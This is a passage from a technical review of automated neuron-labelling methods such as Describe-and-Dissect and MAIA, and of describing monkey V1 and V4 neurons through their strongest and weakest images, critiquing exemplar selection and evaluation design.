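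Crops have an advantage in this ranking. Suppose a unit's activation is 8 over a quarter of a photograph and zero elsewhere. The photograph's mean is 2, but a crop of the active quarter could have a mean close to 8, though a real crop may score lower because enlarging it changes the size of the pattern. Adding crops makes a ranking by mean behave more like a ranking by maximum. It can also make the exemplars less varied, since one photograph can appear both whole and as a crop.

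Bai and colleagues keep the whole images because crops can hide the context. For one unit in the first of ResNet-50's four groups of layers, the crops suggested only "blue", while the whole images suggested "aquatic". They consider "aquatic" the better description, which seems doubtful for a unit so early in the network. Each position in its activation map depends on a patch about 35 pixels wide, in an image 224 pixels wide. A patch that small can't show much of a coral reef. A photograph with a high mean activation probably has blue nearly everywhere, and many such photographs show the sea. The unit may therefore be responding to blue, and "aquatic" may only describe the photographs.

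The case for whole images is stronger deeper in the network, where a unit's receptive field covers most of the picture. For a unit in the third group, the crops were so tight that the captioning model tended to describe things unrelated to the unit. Two whole images among the exemplars made it clear that the subject was dogs. FALCON, which captions only crops, would have lacked those two images. Bai and colleagues support their mixture of crops and whole images with examples like these, but they don't report ratings with and without the crops.

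The remaining steps turn the exemplars into a label:

1. BLIP, a captioning model, describes each exemplar separately.
2. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model, condenses the captions into five candidate labels.
3. An image generator draws ten pictures for each candidate.
4. DnD keeps the candidate with the best combined score for how strongly its pictures activate the unit and how closely they resemble the exemplars.

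Steps 3 and 4 can reject a candidate that fits the captions but not the unit. In a small test, they raised the average human rating from 3.84 to 3.97 out of 5. They can't recover a behaviour missing from the exemplars, because every candidate comes from the exemplars' captions.

Step 2 can also lose a behaviour that the exemplars show. The prompt calls for a label that covers "most, not necessarily all" of the similarities. One of its worked examples gives the label "multicolored textiles" to five captions, one of which describes a windmill. If two of a unit's exemplars showed windmills and the rest showed fabric, this prompt could lead GPT-3.5 to leave out the windmills.

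### Labels from CIFAR-100

Bai and colleagues also labelled units of the same ResNet-50 using CIFAR-100's tiny training images instead of the pool. They describe DnD as "probing dataset agnostic" and write that it keeps its high performance on other image sets. As evidence, they show a gallery of randomly selected units and grade the labels as accurate, somewhat correct or vague themselves, without outside raters.

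Neither the *Describe-and-Dissect* paper nor its project page compares the labels that one unit gets from the two sets of images. Both show separate galleries of random units. The first group of layers has 256 units and the second has 512, so a unit would appear in both galleries only by chance. The galleries can show that DnD produces reasonable labels from CIFAR-100, but not that it produces the same labels as it does from the other set.

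Many of the labels are also broad enough to stay the same under almost any change of dataset. Eight of the fourteen labels shown for the first two groups name a colour, as in "blue-themed scenes" and "green-themed imagery", and any large collection of photographs has plenty of blue and green pictures. Half of the fourteen contain the suffix "-themed", which may come from the prompt, whose other worked example is "red-themed scenes". If so, similar wording across datasets could partly reflect the prompt rather than the units.

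Bai and colleagues scored DnD's labels for output units and found them closer to the true class names than MILAN's. Repeating that test with CIFAR-100 would have been a better way to measure how much DnD depends on the probe dataset. Switching CLIP-Dissect from ImageNet to CIFAR-100 had cut the share of output units it named exactly by about half, and without a similar test of DnD, there is little reason to think it is immune to the same change.

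### A satellite network that seemed to detect fishing

Bai and colleagues also labelled another ResNet-50, this one trained on EuroSAT, a collection of 27,000 satellite images in ten classes such as forest, highway and river. They used a pool of EuroSAT, ImageNet and Broden images. If they again used ImageNet's validation set, only about one in five images in the pool was a satellite image.

Describe-and-Dissect found the word "fishing" in 41.65% of the labels for the last group of layers, or 853 of 2,048 units. Another 29.74% mentioned pink or purple. It then deleted each set of units and measured accuracy again.

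| Units deleted | Share of units | Average accuracy | Classes with 0% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 95.26% | 0 of 10 |
| "Fishing" | 41.65% | 95.26% | 0 of 10 |
| "Pink" or "purple" | 29.74% | 24.33% | 6 of 10 |

Bai and colleagues conclude that the fishing units are irrelevant to the task. The accuracy figures support this, but they don't explain why two fifths of a layer's units would represent fishing in a network trained on satellite images. Each pixel in EuroSAT covers about ten metres of ground, so anglers and fishing rods aren't visible.

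The word probably came from the everyday photographs in the pool, though this is an inference. A unit's exemplars are the images that activate it most, and for a satellite network these could be photographs unlike anything in its training. BLIP would then describe people fishing because the exemplars showed people fishing. The label would correctly describe the exemplars but not what the unit does with satellite images. BLIP might instead have misread satellite images of water, but it would have had to do so for hundreds of units.

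The unchanged accuracy fits the first explanation well. The class percentages match a test set of 2,700 images, of which the intact network classifies 2,572 correctly. Deleting the 853 units left the number of correct answers the same in all ten classes. If these units were active on satellite images, removing them would probably change the result in at least a few borderline cases. Most of them therefore probably had activations at or near zero on those images, so their top images would have to come from elsewhere in the pooled dataset.

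Some units may not have activated on any image in the pool. All images would then tie at zero, and the "top" ones would be whichever the software listed first. Every such unit would get the same exemplars and nearly the same label. ImageNet's first class is the tench, a fish, and its photographs often show an angler holding one. This would explain why the same odd word describes so many units, but it is a guess, and the paper reports nothing that could confirm or exclude it.

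The pink and purple units matter, since the network can't recognise six of the ten classes without them. Bai and colleagues call this a spurious correlation between those colours and the classes. The labels are weak evidence for that, because the colours may also have come from everyday photographs. They also don't compare the result with deleting 609 random units. If the fishing units do nothing, the pink and purple ones are half of the working units, and losing half could severely impair a network whatever those units respond to.

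Recording which dataset each exemplar came from would settle much of this, as would labelling the network from EuroSAT alone. Bai and colleagues took that approach with Tile2Vec, another land-cover network, using only aerial images.

Pooling is safer when familiar images rank highest. Adding Broden to ImageNet hardly changed CLIP-Dissect's results on ImageNet output units, presumably because a unit trained to recognise violins still responds most to ImageNet's images of violins. In the EuroSAT pool, satellite images were not guaranteed to rank highest. Separate labels for each dataset would have made the problem obvious, since "fishing" could hardly have come from the satellite images.

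### Ratings of the top ten images

To compare DnD with older methods, Bai and colleagues showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk the ten images that most activated a unit, along with four labels. The workers rated from 1 to 5 how accurately each label described most of the images, then chose the best one. Three workers judged each of 800 units from ResNet-50 and 200 from a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. Bai and colleagues discarded about a quarter of the responses because the label chosen as best wasn't among those the worker had rated highest.

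| Method | Mean rating, ResNet-50 | Chosen as best, ResNet-50 | Mean rating, ResNet-18 | Chosen as best, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DnD | 4.15 | 50.9% | 4.14 | 54.7% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.67 | 23.1% | 3.52 | 19.4% |
| MILAN | 3.21 | 13.3% | 3.14 | 13.3% |
| Network Dissection | 3.14 | 12.7% | 3.33 | 12.6% |

The ten images came from DnD's own pool and ranking, so the workers judged DnD's labels against the images that had produced them. MILAN selects its exemplars by maximum activation, and its labels may have described images that the workers never saw. Bai and colleagues defend using DnD's images on the grounds that their pool contains all the images used by the other methods. This makes the pool larger, but DnD's ranking still determines which ten images the workers see.

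Elsewhere, Describe-and-Dissect concedes that images ranked by maximum activation would probably suit MILAN better and that no single choice of images is fair to every method. The result also depends on the probe dataset and on whether the active regions are highlighted. The paper advises taking such comparisons "with a grain of salt".

Showing different top images would still not penalise a label as broad as "depictions". *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* illustrates this with an imaginary unit that responds to pets and a dataset of six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The top three images are the dogs and the cat, and "pet" and "animal" both fit all three, but over all six images "pet" has an IoU of 1 and "animal" only 0.5.

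That paper also recommends testing a label on images that were not used to produce it. It then tests 18 measures for scoring labels, checking whether the score falls when half of a concept's annotations are randomly deleted or when false ones are added. Only five measures, including IoU and correlation, passed both checks. Bai and colleagues' raters measured something close to recall, which did not pass both.

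### Choosing images that test the label

Oikarinen, Kulkarni and Weng, who worked on DnD, later helped develop a replacement for this kind of study. Their method estimates the correlation between a unit's activation and the presence of the label's concept over a whole dataset. Doing this directly would be expensive, because paying three people to check one label against ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would cost about $600.

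A random sample is cheaper but usually misses the concept. If 50 of the 50,000 images show violins, about five in six random samples of 180 images contain no violin at all. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore draw some images more often than others, then correct for it. The chance of drawing image *x* is

*q*(*x*) = 0.8 · |*a*(*x*) *s*(*x*)| / Σ |*a* *s*| + 0.2 / *N*

where *N* is the number of images and *a*(*x*) is the unit's activation. *s*(*x*) is SigLIP's estimate of whether the concept is present. Both *a* and *s* are rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The estimated correlation is then

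*ρ* ≈ (1/*n*) Σ *a*(*x*) *c*(*x*) / (*N* *q*(*x*))

where *n* is the number of images drawn and *c*(*x*) is the raters' judgement, rescaled in the same way. Dividing by *N* *q*(*x*) gives less weight to images that the method was more likely to draw. The 0.2 / *N* term gives every image some chance of selection, and it means that no image can count for more than five times its normal weight.

The rescaling makes rare concepts stand out. If a concept appears in one image in a thousand, *s* is about a thousand times larger in magnitude for an image that clearly contains it than for one that clearly doesn't. The sample therefore includes many pictures that seem to show violins, including some that the supposed violin unit doesn't respond to. A rater who sees only the top ten images can't discover those failures.

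The raters' task is also different. They see a label and fifteen images at a time, and select the images that contain the concept. They don't judge whether the label suits the unit, and the activations are used only afterwards.

Oikarinen and colleagues estimated that Mechanical Turk workers get these judgements wrong about 23% of the time, so for a rare concept most of the "yes" votes can be mistakes. The researchers therefore calculate the probability that the concept is present instead of counting votes. If a concept starts with a 5% chance of being in an image, two "yes" votes out of three raise this to only 15%, and three out of three raise it to 66%. A majority vote would treat both cases as certain. The researchers also tried using SigLIP's estimate for each image as the starting chance.

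Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that the sampling and the vote-weighting together make a study about forty times cheaper than random sampling with majority votes. In tests on units with known answers, the estimates for single units were still off by about 20% on average. They also found that the sampling works much better for concepts that SigLIP detects well. In a simulation with 180 images per unit and no rater errors, it cut the average error from 68% to 9% for concepts that SigLIP detects almost perfectly, but the error stayed at 27% for concepts that SigLIP can barely detect. Phrases like "colorful festive settings", which DnD tends to produce, may well be harder for SigLIP than the names of animals.

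### DnD loses its lead

The main study covered 100 random units from the last group of layers of ResNet-50 and 100 from a late layer of the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Five labelling methods produced 1,000 labels for these units, and three people judged 180 images for each label. The total cost was $2,160. The table shows the average correlations for four of the methods, with probabilities based on votes alone or on votes and SigLIP together.

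| Method | ResNet-50, votes | ResNet-50, votes and SigLIP | ViT-B/16, votes | ViT-B/16, votes and SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear explanation, one concept | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| DnD | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |

DnD no longer has a clear lead over CLIP-Dissect. The two are level on ResNet-50 when only the votes count, and CLIP-Dissect is ahead on the vision transformer. Small differences in this table shouldn't be taken too seriously. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan et al., 2025), an earlier version of the study with half as many images per label, reported DnD slightly ahead of CLIP-Dissect on ResNet-50 by votes alone.

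Linear explanations come first in every column, even when limited to one concept. SigLIP probably exaggerates their lead, because it helped choose their labels and then score them. Including SigLIP's estimates more than doubles their score on the vision transformer but raises DnD's by less than a third. On votes alone, linear explanations still beat DnD, though not CLIP-Dissect, by a statistically significant margin on both networks. They also benefit from being fitted to ImageNet's validation images, which the raters then judged. The new study therefore doesn't follow the advice in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* to test labels on fresh images, even though the two papers share some authors.

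A test from Bai and colleagues that doesn't use SigLIP for scoring gives broadly similar results. It uses labels to find units that can recognise classes the network was never trained on. For each new class, the test selects the unit whose label is closest to the class name and measures how well the unit's activation picks out that class, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On CIFAR-10, a set of ten broad classes, Oikarinen and colleagues got 0.787 with linear explanations, 0.763 with CLIP-Dissect, 0.751 with INVERT and 0.697 with DnD. But DnD scored higher than INVERT on scenes from Places365, with 0.692 against 0.679.

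Oikarinen and colleagues reran DnD on ImageNet's validation images without Broden, so their results don't test DnD's pooled dataset. They also replaced GPT-3.5 with a small version of Llama 3.1, citing Bai and colleagues' finding that the older Llama 2 did at least as well as GPT-3.5 on a few output units.

They think DnD did poorly because its labels were too specific, which they blame on top images, and because its quality varies a lot from unit to unit. The study can't separate these causes, though CLIP-Dissect also relies on top images and did better. Running DnD on lower-ranked images, with its other steps unchanged, would show how much of the problem comes from the choice of images. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that DnD may miss what weaker activations reveal, but write that all existing methods share this problem and that they know of no good solution. La Rosa and colleagues had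 already labelled five ranges of activation separately by then.

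## New test images ordered by the describer in MAIA

Describe-and-Dissect generates images only to choose between finished labels, so it can't discover a behaviour that its exemplars don't show. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, introduced MAIA, whose describer has an image generator make new test images while it is still working out the label. In principle, the probe dataset then no longer limits the label, because the describer can test anything the generator can draw.

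### From neckties to a bow tie

MAIA is built on GPT-4V, a vision-language model that here writes short Python programs, reads their output and decides what to try next. The programs can do four things:

- fetch the fifteen images in ImageNet's validation set that activate the unit most, with the active regions highlighted
- generate a picture from a text prompt, using Stable Diffusion
- edit a generated picture, using a program called InstructPix2Pix
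- ask a separate copy of GPT-4V, which doesn't know the current hypotheses, to describe some images or summarise what they share

For each new picture, MAIA receives the unit's maximum activation and a map of where the unit was active. It then revises its hypotheses and runs another experiment. When it is confident, it writes a description and one or more short labels.

MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes this loop for one unit. The unit's top images showed people in formal clothes and close-ups of chins and necks, and MAIA proposed that it responds to facial expressions, chins or neckties. MAIA couldn't tell which from these images alone, because a photograph of a necktie usually includes a chin. It therefore tested each idea on generated and edited images. Adding a bow tie to a face raised the activation, which favours neckwear as the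 explanation. Rott Shaham and colleagues also show a bow tie on a pet and on a child, apparently for the same unit, to test whether the wearer matters.

For the komondor unit, MAIA could request a picture of a string mop to show the cords without a dog. FALCON had no way to look for such a picture.

### Weak responses count only if the prompt asks for them

MAIA's prompts include a warning that a unit may respond to several unrelated concepts and a request to describe each one, but other instructions steer the search towards the strongest response. MAIA is supposed to update its hypotheses only if the new activations are higher than in previous experiments. The experiment log can also include a message telling it to keep going if a new image scores below a threshold set by the top images.

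For the invented accordion unit, those images score close to 10. If MAIA ordered a picture of a radiator grille and it scored 5, these rules would count the result as a failed test, not a discovery. MAIA would also have to think of trying a grille. Accordions bring to mind pianos, bellows and folk musicians, though a test of the folds might lead to window blinds and from there to grilles. DINO's unit 1927 is activated by both rockets and morels, and nothing about a rocket would lead anyone to try a morel.

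With a different prompt, MAIA does look for weak responses. Rott Shaham and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds, in which each breed tended to appear against a particular background, then changed the pairings in the test pictures. They gave MAIA 50 units and asked which respond to a single breed regardless of background. The prompt ruled out any unit that responds to another breed, "even at lower magnitudes of activation".

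A classifier that used only the 22 units MAIA kept got 83.7% of the test pictures right, compared with 77.9% for all 50 units and 75.7% for 22 units chosen by a standard statistical method. The top images came from pictures with the original pairings, so they often couldn't show whether a unit responded to the dog or to the beach behind it, but MAIA could order a picture of the same dog in the snow. The setting was favourable, though, because an earlier version of Stable Diffusion had made the dataset. The pictures MAIA ordered therefore probably looked much like the network's training pictures, which would not be true of most networks.

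### Synthetic units with a known answer

Nobody knows the complete behaviour of a real unit, so Rott Shaham and colleagues also built synthetic ones. Each uses an object detector, Grounded DINO, that looks for whatever a phrase names. A second model, SAM, outlines what the detector finds. The detector's confidence serves as the activation. The main text counts 85 such units, while the appendix lists 88:

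| Type | Units listed | Example | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single concept | 45 | stripes | confidence that stripes are present |
| Either of two | 24 | dog or instrument | confidence for the one present, or the average if both are |
| Conditional | 19 | dog, if there is a leash | confidence for the dog, but only with a leash in the picture |

The last two types are hard to label from top images alone. If the detector is more confident about dogs than about instruments, all fifteen top images may show dogs. Images containing both concepts are less likely to be among them because the unit averages the two scores. A dog scored at 0.8 beside a guitar scored at 0.4 gives an activation of 0.6, so the picture ranks below one with only the dog. For a conditional unit, the highlighted region covers the dog but not the leash, so the leash is easy to overlook. Testing a picture of a dog without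 a leash would reveal the condition.

For each comparison, ten human judges saw a unit's true label and two descriptions, and picked the description that matched the label better. They preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's 73% of the time. Experts using MAIA's tools had also described a quarter of the units, and the judges preferred the experts' descriptions to MILAN's 83% of the time. They preferred MAIA's to the experts' 53% of the time, which is effectively a tie. The paper reports a margin of error of 0.1 percentage points, but about 210 judgements would normally give a margin of nearly seven points.

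These results are less informative about secondary behaviours than the design suggested. Rott Shaham and colleagues don't break them down by type of unit, and about half the units have only one concept to find. A description that mentions dogs but not instruments would still beat one that mentions neither. The two halves of an either-or unit also share one confidence scale, so the second response is often about as strong as the first. A system could do well on this test and still miss a second response in a real unit that is half as strong as the first.

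### Scores on real units

Rott Shaham and colleagues sampled 100 real units each from ResNet-152, DINO and CLIP's image encoder. Eight interpretability researchers labelled a quarter of these units with MAIA's tools. They typically needed seven rounds of experiments per unit, and up to 39 for the hardest.

To score the three labels (MILAN's, MAIA's and the expert's), GPT-4 wrote seven prompts per label for pictures that should activate the unit and seven for pictures that shouldn't, which gave a shared pool of 42. Another copy of GPT-4 then matched each label with the seven prompts that fitted it best and the seven that fitted it least. The image generator DALL-E 3 drew the pictures, and the score is based on how strongly they activated the unit.

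In a second test, people read a label and chose which of four sets of real ImageNet photographs strongly activated the unit. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Network | Test | MILAN | MAIA | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | Activation gap | 1.56 | 2.17 | 2.69 |
| DINO | Activation gap | 1.35 | 2.15 | 3.30 |
| CLIP | Activation gap | 1.06 | 1.66 | 1.42 |
| ResNet-152 | Correct choices | 66.0% | 78.5% | 85.5% |
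| DINO | Correct choices | 48.0% | 67.4% | 81.2% |
| CLIP | Correct choices | 57.2% | 65.2% | 69.6% |

The activation gap is the average activation on the best-fitting pictures minus the average on the worst-fitting ones. This report calculates the gaps from the paper's figures for each layer, weighted by the number of units, because the paper's printed averages for DINO don't match those figures. On DINO, MAIA is well ahead of MILAN by the layer figures and in the test with real photographs, but about level by the printed averages. MAIA also beats MILAN on the other two networks, though in ResNet-152 nearly all of the gain comes from the last group of layers.

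Rott Shaham and colleagues pooled the prompts partly to penalise incomplete labels. If a unit responds to trains and dogs, the label "trains" might be matched with a dog picture as an image that shouldn't activate the unit. The dog picture would then raise the average activation for those images, which should be low. This works only if another label led to a prompt about dogs, so an omission shared by every method goes unpenalised.

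The penalty can also be too small when the second behaviour is weaker. Suppose trains activate a unit at 10, dogs at 5 and everything else at 0. The label "trains" gets seven train pictures, which average 10. If one of its seven worst-fitting pictures shows a dog, those seven average 0.7, for a gap of 9.3. The label "trains or dogs" might get four trains and three dogs, which average 7.9. Its worst-fitting pictures average 0, so the gap is 7.9 and the less complete label scores higher. The test with photographs has a similar bias because it covers only strongly activating images. Rott Shaham and colleagues acknowledge that the labels don't describe a unit's full range of activity.

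### Removing the top images or the generated ones

MAIA and MILAN use different describers as well as different images, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of image choice. An ablation, which removes one part of a system at a time, comes closer. Rott Shaham and colleagues tested three versions of MAIA on the units that the experts had labelled. One used only the top images, one used only generated images, and one used DALL-E 3 in place of Stable Diffusion. The table shows the activation gap for each.

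| Network | Top images only | Generated images only | DALL-E 3 as generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1.99 | 2.23 | 3.11 |
| DINO | 1.85 | 2.21 | 2.15 |
| CLIP | 0.44 | 1.87 | 2.44 |

Generated images alone did better than top images alone in all three networks. With about 25 units per network, the differences for ResNet-152 and DINO could easily be due to chance, but the difference for CLIP is large. Surprisingly, MAIA could find a unit's preferred subject without seeing any top images. The full system, which used both sources, did better than either reduced version, so each source seems to help.

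The test pictures were generated, which favours labels developed on generated pictures. The advantage should be greatest for the DALL-E 3 version, since DALL-E 3 also generated the test pictures. Rott Shaham and colleagues take its higher scores as a sign that better tools would improve MAIA, and both explanations could be true. The ablation also doesn't count how many distinct behaviours each version found. A version could achieve a larger gap by describing the main behaviour more exactly while still missing every secondary one.

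### Failed pictures and early conclusions

MAIA's tools don't always produce the image it requests. Stable Diffusion has trouble attaching a property to the right object, and InstructPix2Pix tends to fail at unusual changes, such as replacing a person with a vase. MAIA often needs unusual pictures, because separating the effects of two things that normally appear together requires showing one without the other. If MAIA requests a bow tie and the picture contains none, the low activation looks like evidence that the neuron doesn't respond to bow ties. The separate copy of GPT-4V could catch the mistake by describing the picture, but only if MAIA asks it to.

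MAIA also sometimes stops too soon. In one case it generated an underwater picture that activated the unit more than any of the top images did, then wrote a label specific to that picture without testing anything more general. An overly narrow label can therefore come from a single picture that MAIA ordered itself, as well as from relying on the fifteen strongest photographs, as MILAN does. The rule about updating only on higher activations may encourage this, since a picture that exceeds all previous activations meets that condition.

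Later systems have tried to correct some of this. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) builds on MAIA's tools to find which visual attributes a classifier relies on. Its agent tests its conclusion on images with and without the suspected attribute, and investigates further if the results don't support it. This test should show when the suspected attribute doesn't matter, but it is less likely to reveal a second attribute that the agent never considered, because it compares only images with and without the first.

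*AnyBottle* (2026) uses a version of MAIA with open models to label visual concepts, including SAE features. This version supplies the top images at the start, so they always shape the first hypothesis. The prompt calls for "one visual concept" and recommends one to three pictures per experiment, and the system makes the agent conclude after 25 rounds. Looking for one concept may suit SAE features, but the same prompt would discourage a second label for a polysemantic neuron.

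There is still little direct evidence on how reliable such agents are for vision units. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) studies agents that analyse circuits, groups of components that work together. It warns that an agent's output can vary substantially between runs, and that agreement with human explanations can hide deeper problems. Both warnings plausibly apply to MAIA. If MAIA orders different images in two runs, it may find a secondary behaviour in one and miss it in the other. Running it several times on each unit and comparing the labels would be an easy way to check for this.

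### Keeping only the images that look alike

MAIA adds images to the top fifteen to find out what they have in common. Hoang and colleagues remove images until the remaining ones have something obvious in common. They start with the images that activate a unit above a threshold and keep the *M* images that look most alike to CLIP:

*S*\* = the set *S* of *M* images that minimises the largest distance *d*(*u*, *v*) between any two images in *S*

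where *d*(*u*, *v*) is the distance between CLIP's lists of numbers for images *u* and *v*. One image that is unlike the rest makes the largest distance big, so the rule avoids mixed sets. Hoang and colleagues then arrange the chosen images in a grid and ask GPT-4V for the common concept.

The researchers filtered the images because GPT-4V tended to refuse to answer when the images had no single identifiable concept in common. They suspect it refused because its confidence was low. Filtering avoids these refusals, but it also removes a useful sign that a unit is polysemantic. For a unit with one clear behaviour and a few stray images, filtering should give a cleaner label.

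For a mixed unit, the rule can drop the main behaviour as easily as a secondary one, because activation doesn't affect the selection once an image has passed the threshold. Suppose fifteen images pass, nine of rockets and six of morels. The rocket images are varied (a launch at night, a museum display, a toy), while the morels are all close-ups on a forest floor. With *M* = 5, the five most similar images are morels, and the label is "morels", even if every rocket activates the unit more. With *M* = 7, there aren't enough morels to fill the set, so the rule will probably choose seven rockets, and the label will change even though the unit hasn't.

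Hoang and colleagues want a label to name the concept that maximises the chance that a random image containing it activates the unit more than a random image without it. Ignoring the rockets would barely lower that chance, by at most one percentage point if they make up 1% of the images without morels. The rockets are even less likely to matter in their validation test, because it compares a concept with close relatives, which for morels would be other mushrooms.

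Ji and colleagues also group similar images, but they write separate hypotheses for each group and test them on generated pictures. For this unit, the describer could keep both "rockets" and "morels" after testing, instead of having to find one phrase that covers them.

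## Strongest and weakest images for monkey visual neurons

Ji and colleagues can give a unit two labels when two kinds of image activate it. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) also write two descriptions of each neuron, one for the images that activate it most and one for the images that activate it least. They study real neurons in macaque monkeys, and some images lower these neurons' activity instead of raising it. FALCON also uses weakly activating images, but only to delete words from a label.

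The neurons come from two brain areas, V1 and V4. V1 is the first part of the cortex to process what the eyes see, and its neurons respond mostly to edges and stripes. V4 processes the signal later, and its neurons respond to combinations of shape, colour and texture. A neuron's activation is its firing rate, the number of electrical spikes it produces per second.

### A model that stands in for the neuron

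In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) used recordings in which each session covered 7,500 to 15,000 different images. Because a monkey can view only a limited number of images, they tested over a million on *digital twins*, which are networks trained to predict how each recorded neuron would respond to any image. For V4, they took a ResNet-50 trained to classify images, kept its weights fixed, and learned how to combine the activations in one layer into a predicted firing rate for each neuron. For V1, they used the first layer of a newer network, ConvNeXt, and adjusted its weights too.

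Lad and colleagues kept 438 V1 neurons and 205 V4 neurons whose predicted responses to new images had a correlation above 0.4 with the real ones. This threshold excluded about half of the V4 neurons. At a correlation of 0.4, the predictions account for only 16% of the variation in a neuron's responses, so some of the twins may be imprecise.

The describer works only with the twin, so for V4 it labels a learned combination of ResNet-50's activations. This makes the study relevant to artificial units too.

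### Why the weakest images can have something in common

Many units in vision networks end with a step called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so they output zero for everything they don't detect. If a unit outputs zero for 90% of 1.2 million images, 1,080,000 images tie for the weakest response. A describer shown fifteen of them would look for a theme in an arbitrary mix.

Many neurons in the visual cortex fire steadily even when the monkey sees only a grey screen. This *baseline* rate gives them room to fall. A simplified model of the firing rate for image *x* is

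*r*(*x*) = max(0, *b* + *e*(*x*) − *s*(*x*))

where *b* is the baseline, *e*(*x*) is how much the image excites the neuron and *s*(*x*) is how much it suppresses it.

Karantzas and colleagues illustrate the idea with a schematic neuron that is excited by concave curves and suppressed by a texture of green dots. The table uses invented numbers, in which a curve adds 15 spikes per second and green dots subtract 15. It shows the neuron's firing rate with a baseline of 20 and with no baseline.

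| Image | Rate, baseline 20 | Rate, baseline 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Empty bowl | 35 | 15 |
| Blank wall | 20 | 0 |
| Peas scattered on a table | 5 | 0 |
| Bowl of peas | 20 | 0 |

With a baseline of 20, the strongest images show bowls and other concave curves, and the weakest show peas and similar textures, so the descriptions would be "concave curves" for activation and "green dots" for suppression. With no baseline, peas and blank walls both score zero, so a reader can't tell from the weakest images that peas suppress the neuron. Top-*k* selection would give "concave curves" in both cases, and a reader of that label would wrongly expect the neuron to respond more to the bowl of peas than to a blank wall.

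To find neurons with enough room to fall, Lad and colleagues use *skewness*, which measures how lopsided a neuron's responses are:

skewness = average of ((*r*(*x*) − *m*) / *d*)³

where *m* is the neuron's mean response over all images and *d* is the standard deviation. A neuron that is nearly silent except for a few images has a high skewness. Lad and colleagues describe the weakest images only for neurons with a skewness below 2, which they call *non-sparse*. These make up 166 of the 205 V4 neurons and 343 of the 438 V1 neurons. The cutoff is a convenience, since skewness varies continuously.

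Recordings support the distinction between sparse and non-sparse neurons. Karantzas and colleagues found that the test image a twin ranked lowest usually made the real neuron fire below its baseline if the neuron was non-sparse. If the neuron was sparse, the image could fall almost anywhere in its real ranking. They also simulated a complex cell, a standard type of V1 neuron. Its simulated output never goes below zero, and its weakest images had nothing in common. By contrast, the weakest images of every non-sparse V4 neuron resembled each other more than random images do, as measured by a model of human similarity judgments.

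Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *A Tale of Two Tails*. They trained their own models of V4 neurons, used them to predict which of 500,000 photographs would produce the strongest and weakest responses, and showed those photographs to living monkeys. For the median neuron, the response to the weakest images ranked at about the 5.5th percentile of responses to random photographs. It was also lower than the response to the blank grey screen that followed, so the images suppressed the neurons.

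In the same study, median skewness was 0.87 for V4 neurons, 2.06 for artificial units in a middle layer of ResNet-50 and 4.43 for units in a late layer. The lowest responses of a twin built on ResNet-50 can still be meaningful, because the twin can subtract some units' activations as well as add others. The same could be true of any artificial unit that can output negative values, such as those La Rosa and colleagues studied in DenseNet-161.

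A V4 neuron's suppressing description seems impossible to guess from its activating one, so it would not be redundant. Gondur and colleagues found that neurons with similar preferred images usually had different weakest images. Karantzas and colleagues saw no consistent relationship between preferred and weakest images, though they had not yet measured this.

### From 1.2 million images to two descriptions

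Lad and colleagues describe each neuron as follows:

1. Run 1.2 million ImageNet images through the twin, after equalising their contrast within the region the neuron sees. Keep the fifteen with the highest predicted response and, for non-sparse neurons, the fifteen with the lowest.
2. Have Gemini 3.0 Pro, a vision-language model, write a paragraph about each image, detailed enough for someone to recreate it.
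3. Have Gemini condense the fifteen captions from one end into a single hypothesis. It covers which features matter, which can vary, and their size, position and colour.
4. Have Gemini turn each hypothesis into fifteen different prompts, and have the image generator Imagen 4.0 draw one picture per prompt.
5. Rotate, shift and resize each picture slightly (though rotations can be of any angle), and keep the version with the most extreme predicted response in the intended direction.
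6. Compare that response with the twin's responses to the 1.2 million photographs.

Because the images are captioned first, Gemini compares fifteen texts instead of fifteen images, and current models are better at comparing texts. To check the captions, Lad and colleagues had Imagen recreate the images from them. The new pictures resembled the originals much more than they resembled random images.

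The method seems to describe the strongest and weakest images separately, rather than using the weakest as contrast images. In one passage of the paper, Gemini looks for features that distinguish the two sets, but the printed prompt contains only captions of strongly activating images, and a diagram shows a separate hypothesis for each set. If the sets are separate, the method could still label the carton unit "cat", because Gemini wouldn't compare the strongest images with the weakest. A picture that Imagen generated from "cat" might reveal the mistake, but only if it contained no carton.

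For one V4 neuron, the activating hypothesis describes a prominent, high-contrast feature like an eye. Imagen generated round, glossy forms with bright highlights, set in skin-like textures, that produced extreme predicted responses. The images covered a smaller range of background colours than the neuron responds to, so a good description can still lead to a narrow set of test images.

### Strong results except for suppression in V1

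The table shows how many neurons reached the intended extreme, meaning the top of the range for activating hypotheses and the bottom for suppressing ones. For comparison, Lad and colleagues rotated, shifted and resized random photographs.

| Hypothesis | Neurons | Extreme 5%, generated | Extreme 5%, random | Extreme 1%, generated | Extreme 1%, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4, activating | 205 | 96.1% | 8.8% | 84.4% | 0.0% |
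| V4, suppressing | 166 | 97.6% | 13.3% | 78.9% | 0.0% |
| V1, activating | 438 | 96.1% | 8.1% | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V1, suppressing | 343 | 56.6% | 23.5% | 47.8% | 4.0% |

In V4, the suppressing descriptions worked about as well as the activating ones, which is good evidence that the weakest images have a theme that words can describe.

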